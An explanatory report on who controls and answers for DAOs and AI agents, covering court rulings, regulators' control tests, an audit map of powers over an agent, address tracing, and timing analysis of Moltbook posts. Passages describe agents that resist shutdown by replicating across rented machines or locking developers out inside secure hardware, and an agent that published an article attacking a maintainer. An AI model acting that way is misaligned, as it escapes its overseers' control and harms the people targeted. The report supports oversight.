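Andrew Samuels brought a similar case over Lido DAO, whose service pools customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and uses it to earn rewards for checking transactions. He bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued on the grounds that Lido should have registered them as securities. Two of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus and the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms that he alleged were partners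 in the DAO.

Judge Vince Chhabria (2024), in *Order re Motions to Dismiss*, kept three of them in the case:

| Investor | What Samuels alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of all those created; guided Lido's development and wrote code | Stayed in the case |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Bought $70 million worth of tokens; announced that it would take part in governance; gave an opinion on Lido's priorities | Stayed in the case |
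| Dragonfly | Bought $25 million worth of tokens; voted to let itself buy more; said it looked forward to a more active role | Stayed in the case, though Chhabria found this a closer call |
| Robot Ventures | Bought an unknown number of tokens; Lido called it a "strategic partner" | Dismissed, because Samuels had not alleged that it took part in governance |

Agreeing to help manage Lido with others was enough to make the firms partners, even if none of them controlled it alone. Chhabria also held that owning tokens did not automatically make someone a partner, because many holders could not meaningfully take part in governance. But he was ruling only on whether the allegations were sufficient. Evidence might later show that the partnership included only the founders, or that it extended to everyone who had voted or even held a token. Samuels could also ask to bring Robot Ventures back into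 the case if he found evidence that it had been active.

Much of the material about these investors came from their own announcements or from Lido's website, so Samuels did not have to link anonymous addresses to people. Investors who want to avoid similar lawsuits may publicise their involvement less in future.

Goverland, a website that tracks DAO votes, published a proposal to pay a company called Dolphin CL 200,000 DAI, a crypto token pegged to the dollar, to seek dismissal of the case against Lido. The proposal warned of a default judgment if nobody responded. Dolphin then appeared in court and argued that Lido was autonomous software with no human management. Chhabria was not persuaded because Samuels had alleged that Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and employed more than 70 people. He also doubted that Dolphin could speak for Lido while disclaiming any connection with it.

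### The case for sparing passive token holders

Miles Jennings, general counsel of a16z Crypto, objected that under Chhabria's ruling even posting in a forum might make someone liable for what other members do, according to The Defiant. Jennings had an interest in the outcome, because his employer is part of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the defendants. The ruling was narrower than his objection suggests, since Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures even though it had bought tokens. Jennings still had some reason for concern, because Chhabria counted a single opinion about Lido's priorities as evidence that Andreessen Horowitz took part in governance, although there was other evidence and the firm had also spent $70 million on tokens.

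The objection is stronger against the ruling in the bZx lawsuit and Orrick's remarks about people who never vote. Someone who buys a few tokens as an investment may have no idea what the DAO is doing and no practical way to stop it. Making that person pay for the harm would do little to deter the people who caused it.

The CFTC's voting test treats people who vote on a DAO's governance as members who can be held liable. One of the agency's own commissioners, Summer Mersinger, dissented from the founders' settlement, focusing on the action against the DAO's members (Skadden, 2022). She argued that tying liability to voting would discourage people from taking part in governance. The test also produces odd results, because someone who votes once against an unlawful plan becomes a member, while a large holder who could have blocked the plan but did not vote does not.

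A better test would consider how much control people had and what they did with it, including whether they held a control key, had enough votes to change the result, drafted the proposal, carried it out or were paid to promote the service. Chhabria's approach comes closest. Its main weakness is that he gave no threshold for "meaningful" participation, so token holders cannot be sure in advance whether they have reached it. Members can reduce the risk by setting up a company or other legal entity for the DAO, which, as Proskauer notes, generally shields them from personal liability. The entity also gives injured people a named defendant to sue.

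### How regulators test for control

International standards already base responsibility more on control than on ownership. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, asks who has "control or sufficient influence" over a crypto service. Under its 2021 guidance, a service's creators, owners and operators may have the duties of a financial business even if the service appears decentralised. Authorities can consider whether these people profit from the service, can change its settings or have a continuing business relationship with its users. The guidance does not impose these duties on individual token holders who lack such influence.

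The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, recommended in 2023 that regulators identify the "responsible persons" behind decentralised finance services. These might be founders, developers, major voters, people with control keys, or whoever runs the website customers use to reach the service. A regulator applying either standard to Ooki DAO would have had plenty of evidence, since token holders controlled the keys and the founders were still proposing budgets and promoting the service. Neither standard is binding law, so it is up to national authorities to put them into practice.

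The preamble to the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation excludes services provided in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary, but includes those that are only partly decentralised. The regulation does not define "fully decentralised", so a service's backers can try to claim the exclusion. An investigator can challenge that claim by finding a company that provides part of the service or a person who can change how it works. It is less clear how small a role would defeat the claim.

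In July 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate crypto markets, by 294 votes to 134, Crypto Valley Journal reported. Under the House's version, one condition for treating a blockchain system as free from anyone's control is that no person or group under common control can direct 20% or more of its voting power.

A fixed threshold is more predictable than "sufficient influence" but easier to avoid. Someone could stop at 19%, or spread a larger holding over addresses that nobody has linked. The result also depends on whether the percentage is of delegated votes or of all tokens. The House's version partly deals with these problems by adding a separate test of whether anyone has unilateral power to change the system, which could catch a person who holds a control key but few tokens.

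### Code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is the hardest case for tests of control. It is a mixer, a service that pools users' crypto assets so outsiders cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, saying criminals had used it to launder money. Users challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. According to Crypto Valley Journal, the court held that immutable smart contracts, meaning blockchain programs that nobody can change, are not "property" that the Treasury can sanction. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own these programs because nobody could alter them or stop others from using them. Their developers had permanently given up the power to do so in 2020. The Treasury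 lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The decision would not have helped Ooki DAO, because the people holding its control keys could change its programs. An investigator who hears that a system is immutable should check whether anyone holds a key that can still alter it, and whether people run other parts of the service that customers depend on. The court didn't decide whether those who create or profit from immutable code can be held responsible for their own conduct.

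That question is now at issue in the prosecution of Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash accused of helping to launder more than $1 billion. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges relating to money laundering and sanctions evasion.

Storm's lawyers have asked the judge to overturn the conviction and dismiss the other charges. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), they cite a Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for music piracy by customers using its service. Supporters fear that the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. The comparison with Cox is weaker if Storm had a continuing role in running the service. The indictment described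 Tornado Cash as including a website and a network of relayers as well as its immutable programs. Relayers are intermediaries that help users withdraw money without exposing their addresses.

People other than founders may also run such parts of a service. Court documents show that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm that helped the government build its case against Storm, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. A complete list of the people and companies behind the service would therefore have included one of the investigators, but being on that list would not by itself make any of them responsible for the laundering.

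The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, heard arguments on Storm's request in April 2026 but had not ruled on it by late August, when she postponed the retrial on the two unresolved charges until 26 April 2027. Those charges carry a combined maximum sentence of 40 years. Storm still faces sentencing for the 2025 conviction, which carries a maximum of five years, according to the DeFi Education Fund.

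## Mapping who can stop, change and pay for an agent

Control keys mattered in the Ooki DAO case because they let particular people stop or change the service. AI agents have equivalents, such as a server password, the card used to pay the model vendor and a wallet key. An auditor can work out who controls an agent by listing the powers people have over it and checking who can use each one.

### Which questions carry over from DAOs

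As with a DAO, you can map control of an AI agent by asking separately who can propose, approve, carry out and block a decision. Somebody sets the agent's tasks, somebody can switch it off, and its wallet may require several signatures or limit its daily spending. Madhwal and colleagues also look at which outside services a DAO depends on. For an agent, these usually include a vendor's model and a rented machine.

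Counting votes is usually less useful, because most agents have an operator and no voters. Even when token holders vote on what an agent should do, whoever has the password to its server can often ignore the result. Votes matter more if the agent's software carries them out automatically and nobody can override them. An auditor would then need to measure how the votes are distributed and identify the people who hold them. More than a third of the top DAO voters in the study by Born and colleagues remained unidentified.

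### Seven powers and how to test them

The control map below is a proposal, not an established audit standard. For each power, the auditor looks for records of who holds it and, where possible, watches that person use it.

| Power | Evidence of who holds it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Administrator list for the machine; hosting contract; any pause function in the code | The holder stops the agent at a time the auditor picks |
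| Change its instructions | Edit history; list of people who can approve updates | The holder adds a harmless phrase the auditor has chosen, and the agent uses it |
| Choose its model | Agent's settings; customer account at the vendor | The holder switches models, and the vendor's logs show the change |
| Hold its credentials | Password and key storage; recovery email addresses and phone numbers | The holder replaces a password or key, and the old one stops working |
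| Move its money | Wallet signers; spending limits; list of people who can edit those limits | The holder sends a small sum without the agent's involvement |
| Pay its bills | Invoices; the card or wallet that pays them | The auditor follows a recent payment back to its source |
| Take its profits | Withdrawals; contracts; founders' token holdings | The auditor follows a past payout to its recipient |

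The auditor should choose the details of each test so that nobody can pass off a coincidence as control. A person who succeeds has the power being tested, though other people may have it too. Failure proves much less, because someone who wants to seem powerless can type the wrong password. To rule people out, the auditor needs complete lists of administrators, preferably directly from the hosting company and the vendor.

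An agent that stops may start again. In *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), a developer says it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good. The auditor can reduce the doubt by looking for copies and automatic restarts, and by watching the agent's accounts for a while afterwards. For a trading agent, it is also sensible to agree on a stopping time that won't leave a trade half finished.

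All the live tests require cooperation. A regulator may be able to compel it, but an injured person will usually have to rely on what is public or ask a court to order companies to hand over their own records.

It is easy to overlook people who can log in to or recover the owner's accounts. The payments company Circle offers wallets for AI agents, and their owners log in with a code sent by email. After researchers contacted Circle, it added a warning, reproduced in *I-HITL* (2026), that anyone who can read the owner's inbox can log in and change the wallet's spending policies. An attacker can also gain access through the company that manages a website's domain. In October 2024, a hacker took over the X account of Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist who had created an AI agent called Truth Terminal. Ayrey told the BBC that the hacker had used fake documents to impersonate him to his domain company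 (Walker, 2025, *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person*). It took Ayrey three days to get the account back.

An auditor who looked only at signatures might also conclude that an agent controls the money, when the person who can replace its key or edit the rules for its payments has more power. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a design for the TON blockchain in which the agent signs with an operator key and a person keeps a separate owner key. The owner can withdraw the funds, replace the agent's key or deactivate the agent at any time. Other services, such as Turnkey, keep the key in secure hardware and check each transaction against rules before signing. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists approved destinations and limits on amounts among these rules.

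The bills can reveal a sponsor whom nobody has mentioned. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define an agent as paying for itself when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are, in order, model calls, outside tools, computing and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues use the formula to work out when an agent could operate without a human sponsor, but an auditor can also use it to look for a sponsor. If an agent earns $40 a day and costs $55 to run, either it is spending savings or somebody is adding $15 a day.

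### A community trading agent with one controller

Suppose a trading agent is described on its website as community-run. Thousands of people hold its token and vote on its strategy, but the votes are advisory. The agent's main wallet needs two of three signatures, and the signers are the founder, the founder's company and an outsider. They use this wallet to top up a smaller one that the agent trades from. The agent runs on a server under a cloud account in the founder's name, and the key to the smaller wallet is stored on that server.

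Moving money from the main wallet takes signatures from any two of the founder, the company and the outsider. If the founder decides what the company signs, the founder can move all the money alone, and the outsider needs the founder's agreement to move any. If the wallet required all three signatures, the outsider could veto any transfer.

| Power | What the website says | What the auditor finds |
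|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Token holders vote | The founder can shut down the server; a vote has no automatic effect |
| Change its instructions | Token holders vote | The founder can edit the files on the server |
| Choose its model | Token holders vote | The founder holds the account at the model vendor |
| Hold its credentials | Three signers share them | The founder can use everything except the outsider's key |
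| Move its money | Any two signers | The founder can sign twice, and can empty the trading wallet from the server |
| Pay its bills | Trading income | The founder's card pays, and the main wallet repays the founder |
| Take its profits | All token holders | A fifth goes to an address with no known owner |

The auditor still has to confirm that the founder controls the company. A company ownership register may help, but the auditor should also ask who physically holds the company's key. If an independent director holds it and can refuse to sign, the founder cannot empty the main wallet alone.

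The founder may cite the agent's record of following the community's votes, but that record only shows how the founder has used their power over the agent so far. It doesn't show that the token holders have that power. If 95% of them voted to stop the agent tomorrow, it would keep trading until the founder acted. The simplest test is for the founder to stop the agent in front of the auditor without a vote.

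Replacing the company with an independent signer would protect the main wallet, but the founder could still rewrite the agent's instructions or empty the trading wallet. The community would have control only if software carried out its votes and no single person could override them through the cloud account.

### Following the money to a person

The address that receives a fifth of the profits may belong to the founder or to someone the auditor hasn't heard of. To find out, an investigator can start with the first payment the address received. A new Ethereum address usually needs ether to pay transaction fees before it can send anything. The sender of that ether may be the owner or an exchange where the owner bought it.

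The investigator then looks for other addresses with the same owner. A single Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, each with its own key. If a payment of 3 bitcoin takes 2 from one address and 1 from another, investigators assume that the same person or organisation has both keys. They also group addresses that show the same distinctive behaviour, and add information from court documents, data leaks and exchanges. An ordinary Ethereum payment comes from only one address, so investigators depend more on behaviour and outside information.

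Grouping produces a list of addresses but no name. The name usually comes from an exchange that checked its customer's identity. If any address in the group has received money from an account at such an exchange, investigators can subpoena the exchange for the account holder's name.

Prosecutors used this kind of tracing against Roman Sterlingov, whom a US jury convicted in March 2024 of money laundering conspiracy and other charges for his part in Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) explains that the government's experts used Chainalysis's Reactor program to link more than 900,000 addresses to the service. They also traced payments between Bitcoin Fog and Sterlingov. The prosecution had other evidence, including forum posts, internet addresses and materials found in his possession.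 An appeals court upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

Sterlingov's lawyers objected that Reactor had no known error rate. The trial judge accepted that nobody had compiled one, but admitted the evidence partly because other checks supported it. An FBI analyst testified that exchange records obtained by subpoena consistently matched Reactor's results. A cooperating defendant also reviewed a set of grouped addresses, which gave an accuracy of 99.9146%. That figure is only partly reassuring, because reviewing the addresses a program has found doesn't show how many it missed.

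*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) measured false positives and missed addresses in Chainalysis's data by comparing it with records from three illegal services that the authorities had seized. False positives were below 0.5%. But Chainalysis had identified only about 25% of the sampled addresses for BestMixer, against 79% for Hansa Market and 95% for Wall Street Market, according to Thomson Reuters' *Crypto crime forensics evolve*. A link that the software reports is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Lubbertsen and colleagues also looked at a second analysis firm, and found it difficult to generalise from their results.

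Grouping addresses can also cause serious errors. Some Bitcoin users deliberately combine their payments with strangers' payments in one transaction, and a program that assumes a single payer will merge all their addresses. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that such mistakes can lead to missed or false convictions. One wrong link is enough to combine two large groups, and *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (Möser and Narayanan, 2021) presents ways to detect and prevent this. False links are probably responsible for some enormous "superclusters" on another blockchain, Cardano, according to *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025).

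An operator who expects an investigation can use a mixer. *Unmixing the Mix* (Tippe and Deckers, 2025) lists the main obstacles to tracing as long chains of transfers, irregular delays and amounts split into pieces, and notes that the usual grouping methods have limits when someone mixes funds properly. Investigators may learn more from the agent's bills, since the operator has to pay the hosting company and the model vendor and may have been less careful about those payments.

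### Agents that supposedly hold their own keys

Some developers say that no human controls their agent's money or accounts. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of such "self-sovereign" agents and analysed ten recorded talks. They name Truth Terminal as the first example and say it independently manages its social media account and crypto wallet.

Walker, by contrast, reports that Truth Terminal drafts posts for X but cannot publish them without Ayrey's input. If it is about to post something truly harmful, such as a call to riot, Ayrey prompts it for alternatives. In October 2024, a stranger created a crypto token called $GOAT, based on one of the agent's favourite jokes. Ayrey asked the agent several times whether it endorsed the token, got the same answer each time, and approved the post. The token's total value passed $1 billion the following month, and admirers sent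 large amounts of the token to Ayrey and the agent.

Ayrey also controlled the money. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes a post in which he wrote that the agent's wallet "is managed by me" until a legal entity could take it over. A wiki is a weak source, but Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* supports it by reporting that Ayrey privately sold the agent's holdings of another token. Ayrey says that he doesn't control the agent's decisions, and compares it to a badly behaved dog that is walking him. Even if the agent strongly influences him, he can still refuse to publish what it writes.

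In early 2025, Ayrey set up the Truth Collective, which is to become a non-profit organisation that owns the agent's wallets and intellectual property until the law lets AI systems own property. Because a legal entity would then hold the money, an auditor would need to know who appoints its directors, who can dismiss them, and whether Ayrey still approves the agent's posts.

Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* points out that Truth Terminal's followers could not check whether its posts were really its own, because its creator also had the passwords and keys. In response to this kind of doubt, developers from Nous Research and Teleport, a Flashbots project, built an agent called TEE_HEE. They ran it inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer's hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect or alter while it runs.

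The developers gave the program the passwords to an email account and an X account. It checked that the email account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one it had generated inside the hardware. It did the same with the X account, linked that account to the email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and existing logins. It also generated its own wallet key. The hardware then issued a signed certificate containing a fingerprint of the software, which anyone could compare with the published code.

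These steps would have prevented the developers from secretly posting as the agent, but people still had power over it:

- The developers could switch off the single machine it ran on.
- The software would reveal the account passwords to a human administrator after seven days.
- The agent relied on OpenRouter, an outside company, to run its model faithfully.

An auditor of a similar agent should therefore first check the certificate, then read the code for anything that lets a person update the agent or recover its passwords. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* also cautions that the hardware's protection depends on the integrity of the code inside it and of the certification process. The certificate doesn't show who pays for the machine or who profits from the agent, so the auditor has to investigate that separately.

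Hu and colleagues state that deployers cannot shut down such agents after launch unless they have built in a way to do so. Several of their interviewees described more human control. One said that most agents today collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or access to outside services. In Spore.fun, an agent-breeding experiment, another had added a switch that shuts an agent down if its market value falls for two weeks. This developer also said that a single key, several signatures or a DAO's rules could govern updates to an agent in secure hardware. Whoever held a single update key would have much the same power as the founder in the trading example.

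The interviews did not test developers' claims. Developers have a commercial reason to exaggerate how independent their agents are, so their admissions of control are more convincing than their denials. One developer, speaking about an agent's token that someone else had launched, said "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly concludes that having a wallet does not free an agent from human control, since operators may still be able to shut down its model or its servers.

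An agent would be much harder to stop if it ran an openly available model on many independent machines, paid for them itself and had no update key. One person Hu and colleagues interviewed thought that stopping an agent whose entire logic was on a blockchain might require pausing the whole network.

### When the operator has died or disappeared

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and causes harm years after its owner's death. The control map for such an agent would have gaps, but it would still include the agent's host. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent with its own money still depends on whoever hosts it, and that shutting down the machine stops the agent however much money it has.

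That changes if the agent can rent new machines and copy itself onto them. Qu and colleagues write that, to survive, the agent must create copies faster than others, such as hosting companies, can remove them. In April 2026, they wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, mainly because agents struggled to earn a reliable income. Agents have become more capable since then, so this obstacle is probably smaller now.

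An operator who seems to have vanished may still be collecting the profits. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developers or to send them part of any surplus, because developers want to make money. Tracing regular payments out of the agent's wallet would therefore be a good way to look for a missing operator. A developer who shares the wallet could also hinder the agent by withdrawing its funds. If the operator has died, the auditor can ask whoever is handling the estate about the cloud account, the payment card and any stored keys.

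If nobody accountable turns up, a court might act against the agent's assets. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software, much as maritime law lets a court arrest a ship when its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. If the shipowner doesn't come forward to settle the claim, the court can have the ship sold to pay it. Qu and colleagues also want courts to be able to freeze an agent's funds, but they would keep some liability for people who materially helped to deploy the agent or who benefit from it. Otherwise, operators could use the agent's legal status to avoid paying for the harm it causes.

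Both proposals would be harder to carry out than arresting a ship. An agent, unlike a ship, may have copies in several countries. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the level of the blockchain, so an order to freeze one might have no effect unless the money passed through an exchange or another company that had to obey it. A court would probably do better to send its first orders to the companies that host the agent and run its model.

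## Telling a person's instructions from an agent's own acts

Someone who can stop an agent or change its instructions may not have told it to do what it did. An operator accused of harassment may say that the agent chose to send the messages, and someone who wrote the messages personally may blame an agent that never existed. Researchers have tried to distinguish such cases, mostly by looking at when an account posts. Their largest test case was Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026.

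### Who was behind the accounts on Moltbook

Within days, Moltbook's members appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reports that the site had left its database open to anyone on the internet. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program. People could also post as "agents" by sending the site an ordinary web request, and the site had no way to check whether an AI model had written the text.

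Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But owning bots doesn't mean writing their posts, and most of the bots were idle. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used data collected on 2 February, when the site displayed about 1.6 million agents, and found only 20,894 that had ever posted.

The open database is a more serious problem for investigators because it exposed every agent's secret key, so anyone who found the database could post as any agent. Wiz's researchers were also able to rewrite an existing post. Moltbook fixed the last of these flaws on 1 February. A post from before then is weak evidence that the named agent, or its owner, sent it.

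### Measuring how regularly an account posts

Most of Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software as MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw has a timer, called a heartbeat, that wakes the agent at set intervals. Moltbook's instructions at first told agents to wait at least four hours between visits. On each visit, the agent reads what is new, decides whether to write anything, and goes idle again. Li (2026) reasoned in *The Moltbook Illusion* that an agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an agent that a person prompts whenever they feel like it should post at uneven ones.

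Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an account that posts every hour with one that posts every day. Suppose two accounts each make six posts, with a mean gap of 4 hours:

| Account | Gaps in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2, 3.8 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
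| B | 0.2, 0.3, 11, 0.5, 8 | 4 | 4.59 | 1.15 |

Account B's gaps differ from the mean by −3.8, −3.7, 7, −3.5 and 4 hours. The squares of these differences add up to 105.38. Dividing by five, the number of gaps, gives 21.08. The square root of that is the standard deviation, 4.59 hours, and dividing it by the mean of 4 hours gives 1.15.

Li took a CV below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was acting autonomously, a CV above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and anything in between as unclear. Account A's posts look like they were made on a timer, while Account B's look like the work of someone who posted three times in half an hour and then stopped for the night.

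The data covered 226,938 posts from 55,932 agents over 14 days. Li left out comments because agents often comment in reaction to something rather than on schedule. Only 9,838 agents (18%) had the five or more posts needed for a classification. Of these, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and 29.9% were unclear.

### What the timing leaves open

A person can write posts in advance and have a program publish them every four hours. Li accepts that operators could imitate the heartbeat by scheduling their prompts. An agent with a standing instruction to praise its owner's crypto token would also post regularly, even though the owner decided what it should say. A low CV is therefore good evidence that software is sending the posts, but it doesn't show who chose their content.

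Irregular timing is harder to interpret. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) lists several innocent causes. An agent may wake early because another account mentioned it, or wait because it has hit a limit on requests. Its owner may close the laptop it runs on or run out of paid model usage. The agent may also visit the site and decide not to post. Lewis concludes that regular timing can settle whether an account is automated, but irregular timing is only evidence.

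Plainly automated accounts can be very irregular in their timing. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined the 100 most active agents that were still active at the end of a 40-day period and classed 99 as irregular, using a threshold of 0.7. Yet these agents' median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and the busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person types. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, so their result doesn't directly overturn Li's classification, but it shows that software working in bursts can easily produce a high CV.

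Moltbook also changed the timer midway through Li's study. Using archived copies of the site's instructions, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook cut the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for four days, then every half hour for four days, would have a CV of 1.24. Li's method would class it as human-influenced even though it had followed its timer perfectly.

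Other timing tests have given much lower figures. Luo and colleagues used such tests to check whether accounts run by hand were distorting their results for 10,659 agents with known owners. One test, which combined several features of an account's timing, flagged 8.8% of the agents as possibly human-controlled. Another, based only on how much the gaps varied, flagged 20.1%. Their sample was different and covered only the first week, but the estimates range from 9% to 55%, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the test.

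If people were prompting the accounts that post irregularly, other signs of human involvement should be more common among those accounts. Li looked for promotional language, signs that a post completed an assigned task, and exaggerated talk about being an AI. Li also examined the X accounts that owners had linked to their agents, for example whether they had any followers. Neither the content nor the ownership signals had a statistically significant association with timing. Li takes this to mean that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human involvement. A simpler explanation is that at least one of them doesn't measure human involvement.

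One comparison did favour the timing method. When Li grouped the posts by topic, irregular accounts were concentrated in the groups full of promotion and spam. But one of those groups consisted of 118 identical posts, which could just as easily have come from a script as from people prompting their agents.

### Does the shutdown prove that the method works?

Li's main check was a natural experiment. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset every agent's login credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% "overall". Li took this to confirm that people were behind the irregular accounts.

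Some of the details are inconsistent. The 36.9% conflicts with Li's overall figure of 54.8%, and using that figure would make the difference smaller, though still large. The start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart, not 44. The site was also not silent between those times, since Lewis quotes agents' posts from 1 and 2 February, and Li counts 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February. Li writes in one place that human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did. Li finished the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

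Even with consistent figures, the check would not show who wrote the posts. A person had to reconnect every agent, so the accounts that came back first were the ones with the most attentive owners. An enthusiast might reconnect an agent within minutes and then let it write everything itself, while someone who dictated every post might not return for a week.

The outage could also have made regular agents look irregular. If an agent's record has 50 gaps, 49 of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours caused by the outage, the mean is 4.8 hours and the standard deviation is 5.6, so the CV is 1.17. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but not this long one. If it stayed in the data, accounts that posted before the outage and soon after it would often count as irregular because of the outage, and the check's result would partly reflect that error.

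Li's results for shorter periods are consistent with this. After the restart, 47.9% of accounts were regular from 3 to 6 February and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February, compared with 15.3% over the whole fortnight. The outage may not be the only reason for the difference, because accounts also have less time to become irregular in a shorter period.

The 54.8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many accounts people were directing. Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted to test the method on, so it has not been validated as a way of detecting human direction.

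### Where six viral stories began

Li also searched for the first post on each of six topics that had attracted attention outside Moltbook. Li attributed a topic to people if the first account to post about it was irregular, or if the topic's share of posts fell by more than half after the restart. The exception was a topic that Moltbook's own instructions had suggested.

| Topic | Timing of the first account | Fall in share of posts | Li's conclusion |
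|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Started by people |
| "Crustafarianism", a crustacean-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Started by people |
| Crypto promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Started by people |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (CV 0.88) | 7.2-fold | Started by people |
| Agents discussing "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
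| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the first accounts was clearly regular, which Li considers the study's most consequential finding. But Li could classify only four of them, and few accounts on Moltbook were regular anyway. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would have about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no regular ones.

The declines after the restart are also ambiguous, because people and agents may have moved on to other topics. Posts about "my human" fell almost fourfold, which Li attributes to a disruption in the site's suggestions rather than to people leaving.

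The consciousness story shows how the timing of posts can mislead. Li traces it to a post on 28 January about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. An agent called Dominus probably wrote that post, since Lewis cites a Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". That night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. A person was clearly not typing its comments one by one, but might still have told Dominus what to discuss.

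There is better evidence that people were behind some of the screenshots that made Moltbook famous. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Tracing a post to an account takes longer than calculating a CV for thousands of accounts, but the result is much more useful.

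Timing is more informative when it links accounts to each other. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li collected in the first part of the study, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person controlled all four, although their varied wording meant there could have been several operators. Nobody identified who was responsible.

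### Clues in what an agent writes

Writing style is a poor way to identify an agent's operator. Luo and colleagues compared agents' posts with their owners' posts on X, using 43 features such as topics, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their owners on 37 of these, but only slightly, with a median correlation of 0.07. That is far too weak to pick one owner out of thousands.

The resemblance was about as strong among agents without a public description, which suggests that agents may pick up their owners' habits through everyday use. So a post that sounds like the agent's owner isn't proof that the owner wrote or ordered it.

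What agents reveal about their owners is more promising. About 35% of the agents had revealed something about their owner that was not in the agent's public description, most often the owner's job, followed by their location. One agent mentioned that its human was in Toronto. Another named its owner's ski-tracking app and reported the app's ranking every morning. Luo and colleagues used an AI model to find such posts, and 12% of those they checked by hand were false alarms. Agents can also invent details about their owners, so investigators need to verify these leads.

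The linked X account may not identify an agent's owner. Of the 18,651 owner accounts that Li found, 31% had no followers, and Li suspects that people created them just for Moltbook.

### The evidence in the MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh investigated only one agent, MJ Rathbun, so he could study it in much more detail. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub, where the dispute took place. Shambaugh reported on The Shamblog that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published its 1,100-word article attacking him eight hours in.

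No one person could have kept that up by hand, so software was almost certainly running the account. But the operator could easily have been awake eight hours into the period, and a single short message would have been enough to order the article. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but this didn't help much because the agent was often replying to other people and the pattern seemed to reflect when Americans were online.

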